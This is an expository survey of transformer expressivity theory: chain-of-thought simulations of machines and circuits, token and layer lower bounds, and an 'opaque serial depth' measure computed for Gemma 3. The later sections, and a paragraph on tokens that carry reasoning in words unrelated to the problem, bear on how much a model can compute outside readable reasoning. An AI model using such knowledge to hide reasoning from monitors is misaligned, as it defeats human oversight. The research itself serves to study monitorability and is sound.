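Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use a machine that replaces "ab" with "cb" as an example. One way to do this is to scan to the right, remember whether the last symbol was an "a", and go back one cell on meeting a "b" after an "a". On the input "aab", the run looks like this:

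| Step | Head over cell | Last visit | Symbol read | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | a | saw an a; write a; right |
| 2 | 2 | none | a | saw an a; write a; right |
| 3 | 3 | none | b | go back; write b; left |
| 4 | 2 | step 2 | a | scan on; write c; right |
| 5 | 3 | step 3 | b | scan on; write b; right |
| 6 | 4 | none | blank | stop |

At step 4, the past moves (right, right, left) have put the head over cell 2. The machine was last there at step 2, when it wrote an "a". After the last step, the transformer looks up the latest symbol in each cell the same way and prints "acb".

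Adding up the head moves is easy for attention, except that attention computes averages instead of sums. At position $i$ in the text, the transformer therefore has $h/i$ instead of the head position $h$, and the same cell looks different at different positions. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalization, which rescales every vector to the same length. The transformer can also compute $1/i$, and the vector $(h/i,\ 1/i,\ -h/i,\ -1/i)$ points in the same direction as $(h,\ 1,\ -h,\ -1)$. After rescaling, $i$ has dropped out. For two head positions $q$ and $k$, the product of the rescaled vectors is

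$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

which equals 1 only if $q = k$. An attention head that picks the highest score will therefore find the steps at which the head was over the right cell. A small additional term makes it prefer the latest one.

A transformer that can do this can solve in $t$ tokens any problem that a Turing machine solves in $t$ steps. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve every problem in P and, by the time limit above, no others. P includes the P-complete problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, which most theorists think have no fast parallel solution. Solving such problems this way can take a long chain, since even $n^2$ tokens means a million forward passes for an input of 1,000 tokens.

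### One token per gate

Li and colleagues have a simpler construction, which simulates a circuit instead of a Turing machine. They number the gates so that each gate comes after its inputs. The transformer then writes each gate's output in order, as a 0 or a 1. Suppose gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. For the inputs 0 and 1, the chain of thought is "1 1", and the second token is the answer.

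At each position, the transformer needs the type of the next gate and the locations of its two inputs. Li and colleagues put this information into the positional encoding, the vector that a model adds to each token to mark its place in the text. Attention fetches the two input bits, and a feedforward network applies the gate. Simulating a circuit with $T$ gates takes about $T$ tokens, whatever the circuit's depth. The transformer needs only a fixed number of layers and a constant number of bits of precision, but its vectors must have a length proportional to $\log n$ to hold the gate numbers.

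The circuit is stored in the positional encoding, so each input length has its own transformer. The result is therefore non-uniform, whereas the transformers of Merrill and Sabharwal use the same weights for every input length.

A token can also add much more computing power than one simple gate. Li and colleagues prove that if the vectors may grow polynomially with $n$ and precision is logarithmic, then $T$ tokens are exactly as powerful as a circuit with about $T+1$ gates, each of which can compute any TC0 function. A chain of thought then links a series of large parallel computations, and the text contains only their results.

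### Early experiments with small models

When the first of these theorems appeared, researchers already knew that prompting a model to reason step by step improved its answers, but they had not agreed on why. To test the theory, they trained small transformers from scratch on single tasks. These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models had only a few layers and were not trained on ordinary text.

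Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, study arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with all numbers taken modulo a prime. They prove that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial size can't solve either problem directly at every length. If the model writes out intermediate steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the vectors can stay the same size as the problem grows. The steps are like a student's written work. Modulo 11, for example, $(2+3)\times 4-1$ becomes $5 \times 4 - 1$, then $9-1$, then 8.

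They prove a similar result for dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by working through a table of smaller ones. For example, to find the fewest edits that turn one word into another, a program first finds the answer for every pair of shorter beginnings of the two words. A transformer can write out such a table entry by entry if each entry depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones. But in this proof the model outputs each entry as a vector, which is rounded and fed directly back in, so the entries aren't tokens from an ordinary vocabulary.

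In the experiments, three-layer models trained on worked solutions were nearly perfect on arithmetic, equations and two dynamic programming tasks. Models with three to five layers trained only on final answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. The worked solution for five equations took about 500 tokens. Models trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on those with 16 to 18, so they had not just memorized the training examples.

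The problems were small, though. The arithmetic test in the main comparison used at most six operations, and the theorems don't rule out a five-layer model that solves all such problems directly. The failures show that training did not find such a model, if one exists.

Li and colleagues trained models of various depths on four tasks, one of which has a shallow solution. With written steps, they counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted every token of the right chain, given the tokens before it.

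| Task | Steps to write | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| adding a list of numbers modulo 2 or 7 | running totals | one layer is enough modulo 2; shallow models manage moderate lengths modulo 7 | better, especially on long lists |
| combining rearrangements of five objects | the combination so far | mostly about 20%, the same as guessing | solved well |
| squaring a number repeatedly modulo a prime | each square | hard to learn | solved with one layer |
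| evaluating a random circuit | the value of each gate | much worse, especially with few layers | solved above a small number of layers |

To test whether written steps helped only by giving the model more to learn from, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same intermediate results at earlier positions, without letting them read those results back in. These models did better than those trained on answers alone, but on the last three tasks they remained far behind the models that could read their own steps, so feeding the results back helps in itself.

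The squaring task is weaker evidence than the other two. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut when the modulus is a product of two large primes, but Li and colleagues used a single prime below 1,000. With such a modulus, one can reduce the total exponent modulo the prime minus one, and the reduced exponent repeats in a short cycle as the number of squarings grows. A shallow circuit can exploit this cycle, so the models' difficulty with the task reflects training more than any limit on serial depth.

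### How many tokens does a problem need?

The simulations show that a certain number of tokens is enough, but the number required matters more to the claim that a model must write down its hard reasoning. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves minimum numbers of tokens without relying on any conjecture about circuits. It assumes Hahn's form of hard attention, in which each head reads a single position.

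The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing a small fraction of the input bits so that each activation depends on at most $c$ of the remaining bits. Each written token comes from $L$ layers with $H$ heads, so fixing at most about $cHL$ more input bits determines that token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, fixing bits this way can determine every token in the chain and the final answer while most of the input is still free. But parity depends on every bit, so the answer can't be determined while any bit is free, and the chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the input.

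The same argument gives minimums for three other problems:

- Finding the median of $n$ numbers takes a number of tokens proportional to $n$. Listing the smaller half in order achieves this.
- Computing the middle digit of the product of two $n$-digit binary numbers takes at least a multiple of $n$. The school method uses about $n^2$ tokens, but a method based on the Fourier transform needs only about $n \log n$ for the whole product.
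- Deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another takes a number of tokens proportional to $E \log V$, where $E$ is the number of connections and $V$ the number of points.

In small experiments on parity with up to 500 bits, models still succeeded when the chain contained only every second or third running total, but not when it left out many more. When the task was to find the median, leaving out every second step already caused some failures.

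These minimums are for the worst case and depend heavily on the type of attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are all in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak's soft-attention transformer computes parity without writing any intermediate tokens. Amiri and colleagues argue that such solutions are hard to find by training, because the answer depends on every input bit and tiny errors in the weights make it wrong. They leave open whether another kind of transformer could learn to solve these problems with short chains.

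A cruder lower bound on the number of tokens also applies to soft attention. Some problems in P provably take a Turing machine at least $n^{10}$ steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's limit on the time a Turing machine needs to simulate a transformer implies that a transformer must write roughly $n^5$ tokens or more to solve such a problem, since otherwise a Turing machine could solve it in fewer steps by simulating the transformer. This argument doesn't assume that TC0 and NC1 differ. But these problems are artificial, and the bound is of little use for tasks that need only a few thousand tokens of reasoning.

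### The same power with soft attention

The Turing machine simulation above does not work well with the soft attention that real models use. When the transformer searches for cell 1,000, the correct cell gets a score of 1 and cell 1,001 gets about $1 - 5 \times 10^{-13}$. Hard attention selects the higher score however small the difference. Soft attention would give both cells almost the same weight, unless the model multiplied the scores by an enormous factor that grew with the length of the text.

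*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025; published at a 2026 conference) gave the first proof that soft-attention transformers with a chain of thought can carry out any computation. The proof simulates a counter machine, so the transformer doesn't have to search for a cell on a tape. A counter machine has only a few counters, which it can increase, decrease and compare with zero, but given unlimited time, it is as powerful as a Turing machine. Each written token names the rule the machine has just applied. To find the value of a counter, the transformer counts how often each rule appears in the text, which soft attention does well.

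For example, the machine tests whether a string contains an even number of a's by repeatedly subtracting two from the count. For six a's, the transformer writes the "subtract two" token three times and then accepts the string. For five, the counter goes from 1 to −1, where no rule applies, so the transformer rejects the string.

Counting symbols is enough only if their order doesn't matter. For other inputs, the transformer first converts the text into numbers. It writes meaningless letters until the length of the text, in binary, encodes the positions of the first symbol of the alphabet, then does the same for each of the other symbols. This requires a special encoding of the distance between positions. It also takes more than $10^{30}$ written tokens for an input of 100 letters, so the proof shows what is possible in principle but not at practical lengths.

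However, it comes with a guarantee about learning. Jiang and colleagues show that an idealized training procedure that sees only inputs up to some length will find a transformer that works at every length. They also trained real models to recognize primes, products and other arithmetic patterns. With the predicted position encoding, models trained on inputs of up to 100 symbols correctly answered every test with up to 300 symbols. Without it, accuracy on binary numbers dropped to almost zero on inputs longer than those in training.

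Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the enormous chains by letting the network grow slightly. For computations of up to $\hat t$ steps, their transformer's depth and width are proportional to $\log \hat t$, and it writes only a constant number of tokens per step. It encodes positions in binary, with one digit per coordinate, so different cells get clearly different scores. It finds the last visit to a cell by binary search, one layer at a time. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

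They also consider models that pause to write a summary and then continue from the summary alone. The size of the network then depends on how much memory the computation uses, not on how many steps it takes. They trained a 12-layer model to solve Sudoku by trial and error, on puzzles that take at most 4,096 tokens without summaries. The model then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which takes between one and nine million tokens. A network of modest depth can evidently learn to carry out a very long serial computation if it can keep writing tokens.

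### What the theorems guarantee

The limits on short chains hold for every setting of the weights, so no training method can overcome them as long as the assumptions hold. The positive results are weaker because they show only that some setting of the weights lets a transformer use tokens to carry out a long computation. Apart from the idealized guarantee of Jiang and colleagues, they don't show that training would produce such a setting. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own construction.

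The theorems also place almost no restriction on what the tokens look like. Feng and colleagues use ordinary mathematical notation, while Li and colleagues use a row of zeros and ones that a reader can't interpret without the circuit. If we swap the words in a model's vocabulary and rearrange its input and output tables to match, it can carry out the same reasoning in words that seem unrelated to the problem. The tokens still have to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, which a row of identical dots cannot do. Whether people can understand the tokens depends on how the model was trained, which expressivity theorems don't cover.

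## Do the theorems bind a real model of fixed size?

The limits on a single forward pass apply to a transformer whose number of layers stays fixed while its input grows without bound. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every such transformer eventually fails on the five-object problem, but the failures could start at 50 instructions or at 50 billion. A model in use can read only up to a maximum length of text, so it may never reach the point of failure. There are finitely many inputs up to that length, and a circuit of small constant depth could store the answer to each in a lookup table. The table would be enormous, but the definition of TC0 limits only how circuit size grows with input length, not the size of any one circuit. Strictly speaking, membership in TC0 therefore doesn't rule out anything for a model with a fixed context.

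To learn something about a real model, we have to count how many layers a problem takes at a particular length.

### A million permutations in 85 layers

Combining a million permutations in pairs takes 20 rounds, and each round takes a transformer a fixed number of layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that this method works for every finite automaton. They call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the input and its width stays polynomial. Their general shortcut needs layers in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, and its width depends only on the automaton's number of states. However, it uses unusual position encodings and different weights for each input length.

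Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, found a construction closer to a standard transformer, though it still uses averaging hard attention and a modified normalization. For an input of $n$ symbols it takes

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5 \text{ layers},$$

which is 85 for a million. A version that works at every length with the same weights, by repeating one block of layers, takes $8\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 9$, or 169 for a million. The shorter formula gives these lengths for networks of various depths:

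| Layers | Longest list of permutations the construction covers |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64 |
| 36 (as in Qwen3-8B) | 128 |
| 64 (as in OLMo-3-32B) | 16,384 |
| 80 | 262,144 |
| 100 | 8,388,608 |

Merrill and Sabharwal give lengths of 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, because they don't round the logarithm up. Every four additional layers double the length. With or without rounding, a model with 100 layers has more than enough for a list of a million permutations, even though no fixed number of layers can solve the problem for lists of every length if TC0 and NC1 differ.

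Some tasks need logarithmic depth. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Fagnou and colleagues that one entity-tracking task with $n$ changes of state requires $\log n + 1$ layers. For a million changes, that is only 21 layers.

Asymptotic results can also make a problem look easier than it is. Liu, Ash and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers is enough for many automata, including the one that tracks four objects instead of five. They use a theorem that breaks such automata down into counters that wrap around and memory cells that instructions overwrite. But their general bound on the number of layers grows like $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states. For the 24 arrangements of four objects, this is roughly 2,000, up to a constant factor. Combining instructions in pairs would take far fewer layers at any realistic length, even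 though the number it needs grows with length.

### More layers, more width or more tokens

Merrill and Sabharwal compare three ways to give a transformer more computing power. If TC0 and NC1 differ, solving the five-object problem at every length $n$ requires one of the following:

| What grows | How fast it has to grow |
|---|---|
| number of layers | in proportion to $\log n$ is enough |
| width, or number of blank padding tokens | faster than any polynomial in $n$ |
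| number of written tokens | faster than $\log n$; $n+1$ is enough |

They tested the first two on the 60 even permutations of five objects, those that an even number of swaps can produce. This version of the problem is also NC1-complete. They trained models on 100 million lists and recorded the longest prefix on which a model still reached 95% accuracy. With the width fixed at 512 and between 6 and 24 layers, the results followed

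$$\text{layers} \approx 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8.$$

About five extra layers doubled the number of permutations a model could handle, close to the four in the theoretical construction. For six-layer models of width $w$, the fit was $n \approx 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$, so doubling the width added only about seven permutations. By these formulas, a 24-layer model can handle about 310 permutations, and a six-layer model would need a width of about $7 \times 10^{14}$ to match it. Extending the depth formula to a million permutations gives 80 layers, although the longest lists in the experiment had 1,024.

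Extra layers are also more efficient than written tokens on this problem. A model that writes one state per instruction makes a million forward passes for a million instructions, while one pass through 85 layers could be enough. But developers fix the number of layers before training, whereas a model can write more tokens for a longer problem.

A model with enough layers for a problem can still run out of room for tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer with $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers can decide whether a path joins two points in a network of $n$ points. In each round, the transformer checks for every pair of points whether some third point links two paths it has already found, which doubles the length of path it can detect. 80 layers are enough for a network of 2.1 billion points, but the construction needs a padding token for each triple of points, about $10^{28}$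 in all. Even a network of 128 points, which needs only 32 layers, requires two million padding tokens.

### Steps that have to wait for the last one

Permutations have a shortcut because any two combine into a single permutation that is no harder to describe. For some other computations, nobody knows how to combine steps this way.

One is repeated squaring modulo a product $N$ of two large primes. Starting from 2, $T$ squarings give $2^{2^T} \bmod N$. Someone who knows the two primes can simplify the exponent first and finish quickly. Everyone else seems to need all $T$ squarings, one after another. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner used this to build time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has computed for long enough. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) explains that most such puzzles are quick to create, but solving them takes sequential work that more processors can't speed up.

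*Scalable Time-Lock Puzzle* (2023) formally defines a function as sequential if even polynomially many processors have only a negligible chance of computing it in noticeably less time than the step-by-step method takes. Repeated squaring is "widely believed" to qualify. *Delay Encryption by Cubing* (2022) uses a related conjecture for a single prime and calls it an "empirical hypothesis". The evidence for it is that nobody has found a faster method.

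A chain of hashes is another example. A hash function turns any input into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that looks random. If we feed each output in as the next input, we can't begin the tenth step before finishing the ninth. Combining two steps in advance would take a table with an entry for each of the $2^{256}$ possible inputs. *Egalitarian computing* (2016) describes a puzzle in which each result also determines which earlier results the next step uses, so nobody can plan a parallel computation beforehand.

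With steps like these, the longest chain that fits into a forward pass grows only in proportion to the number of layers. If a transformer could do one squaring per layer, which is a generous assumption, going from 100 to 200 layers would raise its limit from 100 squarings to 200. The same change would extend the longest list of permutations it could handle from 8 million to about 280 trillion.

The size of the intermediate result also matters. A hash with only ten bits of output has 1,024 possible values, so a table of 1,024 rows describes one step, and two such tables combine into another of the same size. The chain of hashes is then a finite automaton, and the pairwise method works again. But in the construction by Liu, Ash and colleagues, the width of the feedforward network grows with the square of the number of states. If the state could be any of 100,000 tokens, the width would be on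 the order of ten billion, while real models have feedforward layers some tens of thousands wide. A serial computation may therefore have no shortcut small enough for a real model, even if its intermediate result fits into a single token.

P-complete problems lie between these extremes. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of Rule 110, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a table with eight entries determines each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbors. Predicting a cell many steps ahead is P-complete, so most theorists expect that no circuit of logarithmic depth can do it. A fixed saving is still possible, because a cell's value eight steps from now depends on only 17 cells today. A table with $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, entries can therefore advance the whole row by eight steps at once. For a real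 model, that saving could be enough to fit the computation into one forward pass.

### Hard cases and typical ones

Complexity classes describe the hardest inputs of each length. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues acknowledge that a problem can be serial in general while a parallel method handles most cases that come up in practice.

Suppose we add a third instruction to the five-object problem, "reset", which restores the original order. Lists without any resets are as hard as before, but in other lists a model can ignore everything before the last reset. If each instruction has a one-in-ten chance of being a reset, the chance that the last 100 instructions contain none is $0.9^{100}$, or about 3 in 100,000. A transformer with 33 layers for combining permutations, and a few more for finding the last reset, could therefore answer almost every such list correctly, however long it is. Ordinary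 computer programs also often overwrite a variable without using its old value.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that shallow circuits can reach when inputs come from a given distribution. With the resets, the ceiling approaches 100% as lists get longer, even though the worst cases remain hard. For random lists of even permutations without resets, the paper cites a result by Miles and Viola that puts the ceiling at one in 60, the accuracy of guessing. This kind of result has to assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

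Random lists are so hard because we can disguise any list as a random one. Between each permutation and the next, we insert a random permutation followed by its inverse, and we add one more random permutation at the end. We then merge each original permutation with the inserted ones beside it. The merged permutations look completely random, but all the insertions cancel except the last, which is easy to undo. A circuit that was reliable on random lists could therefore solve every list. *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?* (2019) uses this kind of reduction to construct an inference problem on which no constant-depth circuit can beat guessing unless TC0 and NC1 are equal.

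These average-case results still hold only for inputs beyond a certain length, which depends on the circuit's depth and size. He and colleagues tested small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 elements. Models that answered directly did well up to a certain length, after which their accuracy fell toward the theoretical upper limit. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists, and models that wrote the running product after each element solved the task at every length tested.

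### Exact answers and good guesses

In a permutation problem, one mistake along the way makes the answer no better than a random one. In many practical tasks, an approximate answer is still useful. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite data on the board game Hex, in which programs played better the more positions they searched before each move. Only programs that searched during play reached perfect play, but those that searched less could still choose reasonable moves. Reinforcement learning algorithms often approximate in a similar way, by searching a limited number of steps ahead and estimating the value of what comes after.

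Liu, Preechakul and colleagues also construct decision problems in which even choosing approximately optimal actions requires serial computation. They built these problems for the proof, so the result doesn't show how common such problems are.

A model can also make many guesses if each is easy to check. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this on networks they call bridge graphs. Each is a series of junctions with three paths: a short one and a long one that both lead to the next junction, and one that leads to a dead end. A model receives two copies of the network and must determine which of two endpoints is in the same copy as the starting point. They trained four-layer models to write the shortest path, but these models could not compute far enough ahead to tell the branches apart. The models succeeded about as often as random choices would, which is 1 in 768 on the largest networks, and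 each additional junction divided that rate by four. Models trained to write out a full search, including the wrong turns, solved every network.

Repeating the short attempts and checking each path works, but the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove a similar gap for an abstract model in which each step looks up the neighbors of one point. They acknowledge that nothing proves real transformers have this limit. A network with more layers could look several junctions ahead and would need fewer attempts.

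### What training finds

The constructions with logarithmic depth show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Liu, Ash and colleagues tested this by training transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using lists of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the one for five objects, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy. The models had not just memorized the answers, since they saw at most a million lists, a tiny fraction of those possible. But training was unstable, and accuracy on parity fell when lists were longer than those in training or contained an unusual number of ones. The models seemed to count the ones and then look up whether the count was even, which fails for counts they have rarely seen.

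Other experiments on permutations of five objects had worse results:

- Tirosh and colleagues trained a standard transformer for eight times as long as their other models, and it was still at chance on lists of more than 8 permutations.
- In *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), a standard transformer with eight layers reached 0.85% accuracy on lists eight times as long as those in training. Guessing among 120 arrangements gives 0.83%. A variant that passes its results on from one token to the next reached 97%.

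Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*. They found that transformers learn a separate solution for each length, so practice on short lists hardly helps with longer ones. The amount of training data transformers need also grows much faster with length and number of states than it does for recurrent networks, which process a list one element at a time.

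The longest list of permutations a model can handle silently ranges from 8 to about 300, depending on the number of layers and the training, so a failure at 10 is weak evidence about what the architecture allows.

Benchmark results need the same caution. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that a chain of thought improved scores only on benchmarks it classifies as P-complete, and not on TC0 tasks. These labels describe problems whose inputs can grow without limit, but a benchmark contains a finite number of problems of limited size, all of which some shallow circuit can solve. The result is therefore better evidence about what the models had learned to do without writing out steps than about what their depth allows.

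Transformers learn more readily to solve a problem by writing down the steps than by working it out internally. Huang and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent, the standard method, learns to track permutations by writing down each intermediate state. They describe this as the first such guarantee for a problem outside TC0, on the usual assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

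How well this works on longer lists depends on the task. If exactly one instruction leads from any given state to any other, the trained model can handle much longer lists than it was trained on. If many instructions have the same effect on the current state, as when a model tracks only one of five objects, the model also attends to irrelevant parts of the text and can handle lists only up to a fixed multiple of the training length. Training it in stages on its own written solutions can double that length at each stage.

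In the bridge-graph experiments, training also led to more writing. Mirtaheri and colleagues took a model that found a valid path on 21% of medium-sized networks and repeatedly trained it on its own correct solutions. After four rounds it succeeded on 92%, its chains had become longer, and it had learned to backtrack in writing.

Current models may therefore write down many steps that their layers could compute without writing them down. This habit helps anyone who reads their traces, but it supports the claim that models must write down hard reasoning less strongly than a limit on depth would, because a different training method could remove it. Jin and colleagues' small add-on for pointer chains shows that a small change might be enough.

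### A limit for one particular model

We need to use a fixed size instead of growth rates to state a limit that holds for a real model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size condition, every network would count as shallow, because a giant lookup table could compute its function. But "polynomial" has no definite meaning for a single network, because any circuit size is below some polynomial in the number of parameters.

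*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) solves this by allowing at most $10^{26}$ gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. This excludes lookup tables for all but very short inputs. For example, a list of 100 instructions, each of which can be one of two kinds, has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible versions, so a table of them would exceed the limit.

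Let $D$ be the opaque serial depth of a standard transformer by this measure. If every circuit of at most $10^{26}$ gates that solves a task of a particular size has a chain of more than $D$ operations, the model can solve that task only by passing intermediate results through written tokens. This follows from the definition, since a solution without written tokens would be a circuit of at most $10^{26}$ gates with no chain longer than $D$ operations. The result holds even if TC0 and NC1 are equal, and no training method can get around it without changing the architecture.

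It is hard to show that a given task meets the condition. Researchers can calculate an upper bound on $D$ from a model's design, but they have almost no way to prove that a task of a particular size needs more than a few thousand serial operations. The best available evidence that a task needs so many is that people have looked hard for a shortcut and failed, as with repeated squaring and hash functions. On that evidence, a model with a depth of some thousands of operations would have to write down intermediate results to compute a chain of a million hashes, but it might not have to write anything to combine a million permutations of five objects.

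## How long a chain of steps fits inside a real model?

Layer counts are only a rough guide to a model's serial depth, because "layer" has no exact meaning. A normalization step could count as its own layer or as part of a larger one, and an attention layer takes a longer chain of arithmetic than a single matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid these choices by counting gates in a circuit that computes the same function as the network.

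### Counting gates

In their circuits, each wire carries a number at a fixed precision instead of a single bit. They allow two kinds of gate:

- A gate can combine two numbers with an associative operation, such as adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger one.
- A gate can apply a function to a single number, if the function is smooth enough to have a Taylor series or consists of pieces that do. This covers the exponential in attention and the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

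Each gate counts as one step. Building it from Boolean gates would take more steps, but their number depends only on the precision, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it out. For a network with weights $\theta$ that computes the function $f_\theta$, they define

$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \text{length}(P).$$

Here $C$ can be any circuit that computes $f_\theta$ and has size polynomial in the number of weights, and $P$ is a path through $C$. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables. With one processor per gate, the depth would also be the time the whole computation takes.

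A language model runs its network once for each token, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat the whole process of writing a text as one large circuit made of copies of the network. Someone then has to mark points in this circuit as interpretable. From each marked point, we trace every path backward until it reaches another marked point, and we compute the depth of the part in between. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these values. If we mark the tokens in a standard transformer, each part is a single forward pass. The pass for the last token is the deepest, because its attention has the most positions to add up.

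Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but the depth of any circuit that computes the same function is an upper bound on the minimum depth. The network's own arithmetic is such a circuit, except that some of its operations have more than two inputs. A sum of $n$ numbers can be split into pairwise additions, which take $\log_2 n$ rounds, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a very small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output.

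1. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies ReLU. This takes 2 steps.
2. Each neuron in the second hidden layer multiplies four values by weights, all at once (1 step), adds up the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies ReLU (1 step). This takes 4 steps.
3. The output neuron multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds up the results (2 steps). This takes 3 steps.

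The depth is at most $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$. If each hidden layer had 1,000 neurons instead of four, each of the two sums would take ten rounds instead of two. The bound would rise only to 25, although the network would have over 40,000 times as many weights.

### The depth of Gemma 3

Gemma 3 is a family of open models from Google. The smallest has about a billion weights and 26 layers, and its vectors contain 1,152 numbers. In 22 of the layers, attention covers only the most recent 512 tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count 169 steps for each of these layers:

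| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| four normalizations of the vector, 17 steps each | 68 |
| attention | 71 |
| feedforward network | 28 |
| adding the results to the running vector, twice | 2 |

The other four layers attend to the whole text, which takes 181 steps per layer at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Looking up the input token takes 19 steps, and the final normalization and output take 29. The total is

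$$22 \times 169 + 4 \times 181 + 19 + 29 = 4{,}490.$$

The same method gives these bounds for the whole family, where $S$ is the length of the text in tokens:

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | At maximum length | Automatic calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | $4{,}370 + 8\log_2 S$ | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | $6{,}036 + 10\log_2 S$ | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | $8{,}482 + 16\log_2 S$ | 8,754 | 11,268 |
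| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 S$ | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth.

The last column comes from a program that reads a model's code and adds up the steps in a few seconds, while a count by hand can take several hours. The program overestimates the depth by about 28%, because it takes the code as written and misses simple ways to shorten the computation. For example, a neuron may add up six products and then add a constant. The program counts the constant as an extra step, but the constant can be included in the sum as a seventh term, and adding seven terms takes three rounds, the same as adding six.

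The program also gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many feedforward networks side by side, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. This one has 64 experts per layer and uses 11 billion of its 91 billion weights for each token. Gemma 3 12B uses about as many weights per token, but the program gave it a depth of 11,268. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than ordinary ones.

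The mixture-of-experts model also has only 28 layers to Gemma 3 12B's 48, though, and its calculation assumed a text of 512 tokens rather than 128,000. Text length makes little difference, since a limit of 512 tokens would lower Gemma's hand-counted bound by less than 3%. The number of layers matters much more. With 28 layers, Gemma would come to about 6,600 by the program's count. Much of the reduction therefore comes from having fewer layers, which a mixture of experts makes easier because developers can add weights side by side instead of stacking more layers.

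### Which tokens count as interpretable

Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, first published their variant in September 2026. Their main change is a fixed rule for deciding which tokens interrupt an opaque path. A token does so if it is "natural-language-rooted", which has three requirements:

1. The model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people can understand. Code, images and audio qualify as well as prose.
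2. Its developers have not since expanded what it can output at that point. Feeding back hidden vectors, blends of several tokens or newly invented tokens would break this rule.
3. They have not altered the model to treat the tokens as another type of data, such as an encoding of a network's activations.

Training therefore must not send gradients, the signals used to adjust each weight, backward through a token as if it were a continuous quantity. Ordinary training meets this condition because sampling a token blocks the gradient.

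Developers can check all of these conditions before training a model. Ordinary post-training, including reinforcement learning that penalizes long traces, doesn't affect the result.

The gates differ too, since each can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. The circuit may round numbers differently from the real network, but it has to behave the same way, so a shallower model with the same benchmark scores doesn't count.

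With these gates, Sheffield and colleagues found a much lower bound for Gemma 3 1B. They treat the weights as constants, so one gate can multiply two activations by their weights and add the results. Gemma's activations have only 16 bits, so two fit on one wire and the first round of a sum can combine four of them. Most of the normalization can run in parallel with the matrix multiplications. A layer with a 512-token window then takes 73 steps, a layer that attends to the whole text takes 79, and producing the output takes 32:

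$$22 \times 73 + 4 \times 79 + 32 = 1{,}954.$$

This is less than half of 4,490 for exactly the same model, so numbers from the two methods aren't comparable.

### More layers or wider layers

For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr).$$

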